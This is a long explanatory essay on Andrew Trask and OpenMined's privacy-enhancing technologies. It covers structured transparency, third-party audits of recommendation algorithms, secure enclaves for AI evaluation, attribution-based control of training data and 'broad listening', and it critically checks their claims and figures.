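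The *bundling problem* is that a fact someone wants to share often comes attached to other information. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with a driver's licence in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. A barman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but he also sees her height and eye colour. She can't show him only her date of birth, because he checks the date by comparing the rest of the card with her appearance.

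Cryptography offers a way to avoid this bundling. An authority can sign the single statement "over 18" with a private key, and the barman's phone can check the signature with the matching public key. The course notes for OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* suggest giving every adult a key that proves only that they belong to the group. But an adult could copy that key to a younger brother's phone, which brings back the copy problem. The photograph ties a licence to its owner, so a system that removes the photograph needs some other tie, such as a phone that unlocks the key only for the right face.

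Bluemke, Trask and their colleagues added the *edit problem* in 2023. Whoever stores a piece of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Their example is an AI model that passes an audit and is altered before delivery. The standard defence is a hash, which is a number computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the number completely. An auditor can sign the hash of the approved model, and the buyer can check that the delivered model has the same hash. The buyer can't do this if the model stays on the company's servers and the buyer sees only its answers. The company then has to prove that each answer came from the model with that hash, which is much harder.

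An obvious remedy for all three problems is to appoint an overseer, but this leads to the *recursive oversight problem*, in which each overseer has to be watched by another who sees more. In the course's example, a student uses medical records for research and a supervisor is supposed to prevent misuse. The supervisor can't see what happens to the records if they are on the student's laptop. Keeping them on the supervisor's machine instead would let the supervisor misuse them, so the university would have to watch the supervisor.

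### Five guarantees for an information flow

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five parts, which they explain with a letter. The table applies the same parts to Alice's scan.

| Part | Guarantee | In a letter | In Alice's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot read it | The envelope | Bob never sees the photograph |
| Output privacy | The reader cannot work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving private details out | The score doesn't expose the model or its training patients |
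| Input verification | The inputs come from a source the reader trusts | The signature | The model is the one a regulator approved |
| Output verification | The processing was what everyone agreed on | The wax seal | Bob ran the whole model, without shortcuts |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A safe with a combination lock | Alice decides who reads the score |

The letter is a good example of the two kinds of privacy but a poor example of output verification, because a post office doesn't compute anything. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of verification are hard to tell apart in such cases.

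People often confuse input privacy with output privacy, and the course has a good example of the difference. Trask runs an encrypted survey of 1,000 students and learns only that their average age is 27. He then repeats it without one student and gets 26.98. The ages total 27,000 in the first survey and about 26,953 in the second, so the missing student is about 47. (The notes give 20 by mistake, but the attack works.) The encryption protected every input, but the two outputs together still revealed the student's age. Differential privacy is the paper's main remedy.

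Input verification is difficult for a researcher who cannot see the data. In the course's example, 635 owners offer breast-cancer records at $10 a day. Forty are well-known hospitals with reputations to protect. For the others, Trask proposed signed reviews: an early user trains a model for free, tests it on data she already trusts, and reports whether it worked. An owner could still collect good reviews and then swap the dataset, so each review would have to include a hash of the data it describes.

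To deal with recursive oversight, Trask and colleagues combine output verification with input privacy. An auditor could test a company's hidden records for signs of fraud, check that the tests ran correctly and learn only the results. The course notes offer flow governance as a remedy for the same problem. If five organisations hold shares of a dataset and all five must agree to every computation, none of them can misuse it alone or see more than the others. But if one share is lost, the data becomes permanently inaccessible. The holders can instead let any three of the five decide, which keeps the data usable if a share is lost but allows three of them to conspire. The notes call shared control "a genuine solution". It improves on a single powerful watcher, though someone still has to choose holders who are unlikely to collude.

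### What became of the 2020 forecasts

Trask told the MIT audience that 2020 would be the year of the first pilots, some of which were not yet public. The best-documented ones came two or three years later. In its 2022 reply to a White House request for information, OpenMined named Twitter and the UN PET Lab, a United Nations project on privacy technology, as deployment partners.

The Twitter partnership was the more ambitious of the two. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had studied whether the site's algorithms amplified political content, and it wanted outsiders to be able to do similar research on data the company couldn't publish. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* described the idea as a thesis still being tested. Twitter planned to share its actual data only at a later stage, and it called the investment "just a first step"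 in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*.

In September 2022 the leaders of New Zealand and France announced a larger project to let independent researchers study recommendation algorithms using OpenMined's software. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content formed after the 2019 shootings in Christchurch. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, describes the project as a partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter. OpenMined reports that Microsoft pledged $500,000.

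*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how this worked at Dailymotion, a French video site, in 2023. The company put each video's title and tags on a secure server, along with how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Researchers wrote their code on mock data, then submitted it with a question and an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and ran the code. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the data, the project avoided a long legal review.

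The pilot was strong on the privacy parts of the five and weak on the verification parts. Beers and Toner say future versions could protect against a company that deletes records or swaps models. The edit problem therefore remains, and the reassuring result depends on Dailymotion having uploaded complete and accurate data.

Beers and Toner mention similar work with Twitter and LinkedIn. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, a summary of the project's technical report, lists LinkedIn and Dailymotion as the audit sites but leaves out Twitter, which had changed owners in October 2022. Trask still listed X/Twitter among OpenMined's partners in November 2023.

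Trask's forecast that companies would adopt first, and for commercial reasons, was at best half right. He had expected them to earn money by selling answers instead of copies, but the Christchurch pilots happened because governments wanted to know what recommendation algorithms were doing and a few platforms agreed to be studied. Large firms do use differential privacy in their own products, however, and so does the US Census Bureau, as he predicted. None of these projects included the registry or data bank that would track a person's privacy budget across institutions, which Trask had said would take a while.

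### Who decides which questions are allowed

Trask and colleagues point out that even if all five guarantees hold, a company could train an algorithm on people's online activity without seeing any of it, add the right amount of noise, and use what it learns to manipulate them. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask of an ideal information flow, "ideal for whom?" They limit the paper to means because communities disagree about ends.

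Flow governance partly addresses the copy problem. One example is smart electricity meters, which can reveal when people are at home and even what they watch on television. Consumer groups would share control of the meter data with the power company and could veto a question about who is away on weekdays. They would have much less control over an answer they had approved, because the copy problem applies to conclusions as much as to data. If the company learns that one district hardly cuts its use when prices rise, it can charge that district more, and cryptography cannot prevent this.

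Trask gave his fullest reply in *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), prepared for a session on transparency and copyright on 29 November. He uses the sniffer dog example again, this time to argue that the danger in outside research comes mostly from what researchers see along the way, and much less from the answers they came for. If technology removes that extra exposure, the data owner no longer has to ask whether to trust the researcher. The owner only has to ask "Should this question be answered?" and whether this is the right way to ask it.

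His example was whether an AI system is linked to mental-health problems. The platform has records of what its algorithm showed people, and medical institutions such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have records of people's health, but neither can release them. Trask described a researcher in pyjamas in a New York apartment who sends one computation to both and gets back only the result. He wrote that she would learn "absolutely no other private information". This overstates the protection, because differential privacy limits what a result reveals about each person but does not reduce it to zero. The two institutions would also need to match their records person by person, and a link between use and illness would not show which caused the other.

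Still, judging a question is easier than judging a person. A committee can read the question and its code, and the researcher cannot move on to something else unnoticed. The committee must also consider questions together because, as the survey of students' ages shows, two questions that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

In OpenMined's pilots, the company under study served as the committee, and Beers and Toner point out that it could approve or refuse every question. A platform that expects an embarrassing answer can therefore refuse, though it can no longer cite privacy or trade secrets as the reason. They want legislation as a backstop, such as the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to provide data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. Trask made a less specific request to the Senate, writing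 that the technology was "not yet widely deployed", that it needed sturdier software and more companies, and that regulators would have to give it political legitimacy.

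## Talks on language models and control over data, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Trask turned to the data inside language models and gave a talk at Cohere, a company that builds these models. *Interviewing Andrew Trask on how language models should store (and access) information*, an hour-long Interconnects podcast released on 10 October 2024, covers the future of AI and "why data breakthroughs dominate", according to its notes.

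Trask and Lacey Strahm make a similar argument in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They write that more chips without more data are like a massive truck with only enough fuel for a sedan. Their examples include ImageNet, which Trask had already cited at MIT; the early GPT models, which they credit to OpenAI's skill in assembling text; and DeepMind's Go programs, which generated their own data by playing. The Go example supports the importance of data, but it also shows that a laboratory can sometimes make data instead of asking owners for it. Trask and Strahm warn that progress could stagnate without private data, but models have since improved quickly without anything close to a million times more of it.

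### Secure enclaves and separate data stores

About thirteen minutes of Trask's Interconnects appearance covered secure enclaves and pre-release testing of AI models with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the British government's AI Safety Institute. In such tests, the institute keeps its questions secret because a company that had them could train its model to pass, and the company keeps its model's weights secret because anyone with a copy could run the model.

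A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's owner cannot read. The chip computes a hash of the code inside the enclave and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The institute and the company use the signed hash to check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on, and each encrypts its secret so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave runs the model on the questions and releases only the score, such as 37 dangerous answers out of 500.

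Using an enclave is much faster than secret sharing because the chip does ordinary arithmetic. But both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken into earlier enclaves. The institute also needs a hash of the weights so it can check that they haven't been edited.

Trask and his host then spent about twenty minutes on language models that keep some of their knowledge outside their weights. An ordinary model stores facts about Paris in the same numbers that it uses for grammar. RETRO, a DeepMind model from 2021, looks up passages in a database as it writes. SILO (2023) was trained on permissively licensed text and keeps legally riskier text in a separate store, where its operator can delete a book without retraining the model. But the operator still decides whether to delete it, and Trask wants the book's owner to decide.

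### How copying and addition remove control

Trask calls his goal attribution-based control. The essay defines this as data owners controlling which AI predictions their data supports, and users controlling which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. A hospital could then let its data support cancer diagnoses but not help an insurer set prices. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* describes this control as a matter of degree, with owners deciding "how much intelligence to give each AI prediction".

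Data owners first lose control of their data when they hand over a copy, which is the copy problem. They lose control again during training, through what OpenMined calls the addition problem. The position paper *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* illustrates the addition problem with two sums, 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7. Someone who sees only the 7 cannot tell which numbers produced it.

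Training also makes each contribution depend on earlier ones. In the one-weight model of doctor visits from the start of this account, a family with three children and nine visits moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. A second family has two children and made two visits. Its gradient at 2.18 is $2(2 \times 2.18 - 2)(2) = 9.44$, so with the same step size of 0.01 the weight falls to 2.0856. If the first family withdraws, subtracting its step of 0.18 leaves 1.9056. Training on the second family alone would have given 1.92. The results differ because subtracting the first family's step doesn't undo its effect on the second family's step.

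OpenMined concludes that current systems "mathematically delete" the link between source and prediction. The final weights do lose that link, but an operator who keeps the data can still measure a source's influence by retraining without that source. This takes a lot of computation. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes an earlier study that trained three million small image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset to estimate such influences. Methods that approximate the effect from gradients need less computation, but their assumptions often fail in deep learning.

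Owners would also have to trust whoever did the calculation. A company that pays owners by influence could halve every score and save half the money. Karchmer and colleagues designed a check that catches this cheating, and the number of retrainings it needs does not grow with the dataset. That is an advance, but a hospital still couldn't afford to retrain a large language model even a few times.

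### Models in separately owned parts

Trask proposes instead to keep the contributions separate from the start. On Computer Says Maybe in 2025, he described a model split into tens, hundreds or thousands of smaller models, each under a different person's control. When someone asks a question, the system gives each model a weight and combines them. He calls this "deep voting".

OpenMined's position paper proposes a shared core that would learn knowledge with no particular owner, such as English grammar, by ordinary addition. A company's manufacturing process would stay in the company's own part. Differential privacy would separate the two by adding noise, which hides a pattern that appears in a single source but not one that appears in thousands, so only the widespread pattern enters the core.

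The paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that this filter works, that the remaining knowledge divides by owner, and that parts from different owners combine efficiently. Trask and Strahm nevertheless told policymakers that attribution-based control was "an achievable present reality". The evidence supports something weaker:

- RETRO matched GPT-3 with 7.5 billion weights against 175 billion, so moving knowledge into a database need not make a model worse. But DeepMind controlled the whole database.
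- PATE, a method that trains a "teacher" model on each portion of the data and lets the teachers vote, scored 98.5% on handwritten digits with differential privacy. A model without privacy protection scored 99.2%.
- Averaging models trained at separate sites cut accuracy on digits from 98.69% to 96.29% when the sites held different kinds of examples.

Digit recognition is an easy task, one Trask had complained about at MIT, and good results on it are weak evidence that a thousand hospitals could jointly generate a paragraph of text.

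FlexOlmo, a 2025 language model from the Allen Institute for AI that Trask and Strahm cite, comes closer. Each data owner trains an "expert" on its own data alongside a frozen copy of a public model, so that the experts can be combined later. The operator of the combined model can switch off any expert. Its developers reported an average improvement of 41% over the public model alone. Owners keep their raw data but hand over the expert, so they still have to trust the operator to switch it off when they ask.

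Privacy and attribution also conflict when the data owner is one person. A hospital with 50,000 patients can show that its data improved an answer while noise hides each patient. But if a woman contributes only her own record, the noise that hides her leaves the system almost no contribution to measure and pay her for.

### One query through the system

Encryption is meant to remove the need to trust an operator. Suppose a doctor asks how likely it is that her patient has a certain rare disease, and two hospitals and a medical publisher own parts of the model. The technologies that Trask and Strahm list could work together like this:

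1. The doctor gives hospital A a weight of 50%, hospital B 30% and the publisher 20%. Her computer checks each owner's enclave and encrypts the question so that only the enclaves can read it.
2. Each enclave applies its owner's rules. Hospital A might accept questions from licensed doctors and refuse insurers.
3. The enclaves run their parts of the model. Hospital A's part gives a probability of 80%, hospital B's 60% and the publisher's 30%.
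4. Secure multi-party computation combines the three without showing any owner the others' answers: $0.5(80) + 0.3(60) + 0.2(30) = 64$.
5. The system adds a little noise so that nobody can reconstruct patient records through repeated questions. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that every part ran correctly without revealing the data or weights.
6. The doctor decrypts the answer, about 64%, and the owners receive their payments.

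If she distrusts the publisher, she can leave it out and rescale the other weights, which gives $(40 + 18)/0.8 = 72.5\%$. She can see what the publisher's part contributed without retraining anything, which is the main advantage of a split model over tracing influence afterwards.

Step 2 is hard because an owner is supposed to control which predictions it supports without seeing the question. The owner has to write rules in advance and rely on software in the enclave to apply them. A researcher and an insurer could send the same question, so the rules would have to cover who is asking and what they may do with the answer.

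Trask and Strahm compare the extra computation to that of HTTPS, the encryption that websites already use. The comparison may be fair for enclaves, but multi-party computation is far slower, even for small neural networks. Language models also produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If the owners combine their predictions for every token and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, network delay alone adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Looking up passages once at the start would avoid most of that delay.

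Trask defended the essay on Hacker News, a technology forum, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. One commenter called its use of homomorphic encryption an enormous "hand wave". Trask answered that merging separately trained models only requires adding encrypted numbers, which is very fast. He is right about addition, but that doesn't mean a whole model would run quickly under encryption.

OpenMined calls the result "network-sourced" AI, to distinguish it from models whose weights are open to everyone or closed to everyone but the company. Its post *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* compares it to a chemist's dropper, which releases a measured dose. An owner might share a song's general feeling without sharing the song itself. According to the post, nobody has yet worked out what such doses would consist of.

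### Is there a million times more data?

Trask and Strahm compare an estimated 180 to 200 zettabytes of digitised data with a few hundred terabytes in the largest training sets. The largest training set in their table, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is 180 terabytes.

$$\frac{180 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bytes}}{180 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}} = 10^9$$

With 300 terabytes as the denominator, the ratio is 600 million, so on the essay's own figures "a million times more" is too low by a factor of hundreds. AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* reports that Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined has used the same comparison, calling current training sets "a drop in the ocean".

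The comparison is still misleading, because bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn. Ten security cameras, each recording two gigabytes an hour, produce about 175 terabytes a year, nearly as much as Behemoth's training text. The 180-zettabyte figure is also a projection for 2025, and such projections usually include copies and streamed video.

Counting only text makes the gap much smaller. OpenMined estimates in its position paper that people write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year, roughly 3,500 times the largest training sets it considered. The ratio is about 1,800 for Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens. Both ratios are uncertain because the paper also lists 1,850 trillion tokens a day for emails and instant messages, twelve times its daily total for all text. If 1,850 trillion is instead the total for all stored messages, they amount to about 60 Behemoth training sets.

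On Hacker News, a commenter called jerf argued that petabytes of temperature readings would make a language model worse, and that nobody would label the world's data with complicated permissions. Others said that extra data soon becomes redundant, or that a customer-service model hardly needs a petabyte. Trask agreed "in spirit" that data is not interchangeable, and said it was unclear whether doubling the text scraped from the internet would teach a model much more. His better argument was that whole categories of data, above all medical records, are missing from the internet, and that a small amount of the right data could matter more for predicting cancer than a zettabyte of video.

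If only one byte in a million is distinct, useful and obtainable, that leaves 180 petabytes, still a thousand times Behemoth's training set. Nobody knows the true fraction, but Trask's argument does not depend on it being large. Computing power is a tighter limit. Trask and Strahm argue that laboratories cannot secretly be using 100 times more data, because training would take 100 times more computing. By the same reasoning, training on a million times more data would take a million times more computing. Split models ease the problem only if each query uses a few relevant parts.

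Several commenters doubted that AI companies would pay honestly, and Trask replied that he was proposing enforcement rather than trust. Enforcement would have to cover the sellers too. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant in joint training can inflate its measured contribution without making the model less accurate. The attack targets scores from joint training, but any system that pays by measured contribution gives people a reason to look for similar tricks.

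### Broad listening

On Computer Says Maybe, Trask said the most mature version of this technology would be a way to communicate. Broadcasting lets one person speak to millions. He calls the reverse *broad listening*, in which one person takes in and combines what a great many people know. People already do this through literature, which is slow, through samples, which may be unrepresentative, and through statistics, which lose nuance. He imagines something like the messaging app Signal that would let a user converse with everyone in Nebraska, or everyone who recently faced the same problem, while AI combines what those people have chosen to make available.

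Trask named three obstacles. *Information overload* means nobody can read a million replies, so people let news feeds and broadcasters choose for them. *Privacy* means only institutions that hold many people's records, such as banks and health services, can draw on the most useful experiences. *Veracity* is the problem of knowing what is true, which people leave to journalists and researchers. In his plan, split models would handle the volume and encryption would protect privacy. For veracity, he wants a "web of trust" that would let users ask friends of friends and find many separate routes to the same event.

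Separate routes help only if the people they lead to are independent of each other. If ten witnesses are each wrong one time in five, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, when their errors are independent, but one in five when they all rely on the same post. Trask also said that users would not learn personal data about any particular person. That would be hard to guarantee when a user narrows the group to a few friends of friends, because the noise needed to hide each of them could drown out the answer.

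Trask traced his view of AI as communication to *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which he called the most important paper he had ever read. He said its lesson is that people communicate by bringing their mental models into line. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published the paper in 1968, six years after Licklider joined ARPA, the American defence research agency. Trask mistakenly dated it to about 1958, just before Licklider joined the agency.

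### Who would pay for it

Trask addressed incentives in his Foresight Institute seminar. Foresight had drawn up a "tech tree" of techniques for secure AI and the weaknesses of each. According to the seminar's abstract, Trask would combine the techniques into one system and ask what was stopping people from building it. The listing is undated, but it links to a podcast on broad listening, probably the Computer Says Maybe episode, so the talk most likely took place in late 2025 or 2026.

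On Computer Says Maybe, Trask proposed public funding as the solution. He argued that whoever is rich enough to build a new information technology first usually controls it for a long time. He said the internet was the exception because the American government paid for it before companies had a reason to, and its free protocols spread too widely to replace. Trask wants governments to "front run" venture capital in the same way. He and Strahm propose a development programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA), subsidies for early users from the National Science Foundation, and technical standards from NIST. Trask also named Britain's planned National Data Library as a possible funder.

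Some of his details were wrong. AT&T, whose lines carried the ARPANET, broke up about fifteen years after the network began, not "a few years later". New internet addresses have 128 bits, not 64. But his main example is accurate. From 1990 the American government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, a rival to the TCP/IP protocols, and the effort failed largely because so many networks already used TCP/IP.

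The internet is a less comforting precedent for control over data. Its protocols are still open, but a few companies built search engines and social networks on them and collected the data that Trask now wants to free. He and Strahm describe hoarding data to sell advertising as "the core business model of the internet".

The podcast's host, Alix Dunn, said in her introduction that concentrated power and corporate control seemed essential to what large language models do, and that she remained sceptical about decentralising them. She also disclosed that she had very recently joined OpenMined's board. Trask's design doesn't remove her worry, because the separately owned parts still need a shared core that can reason and write. Training a good one takes an enormous amount of computing power, and whoever pays for it could set the terms for everyone else.
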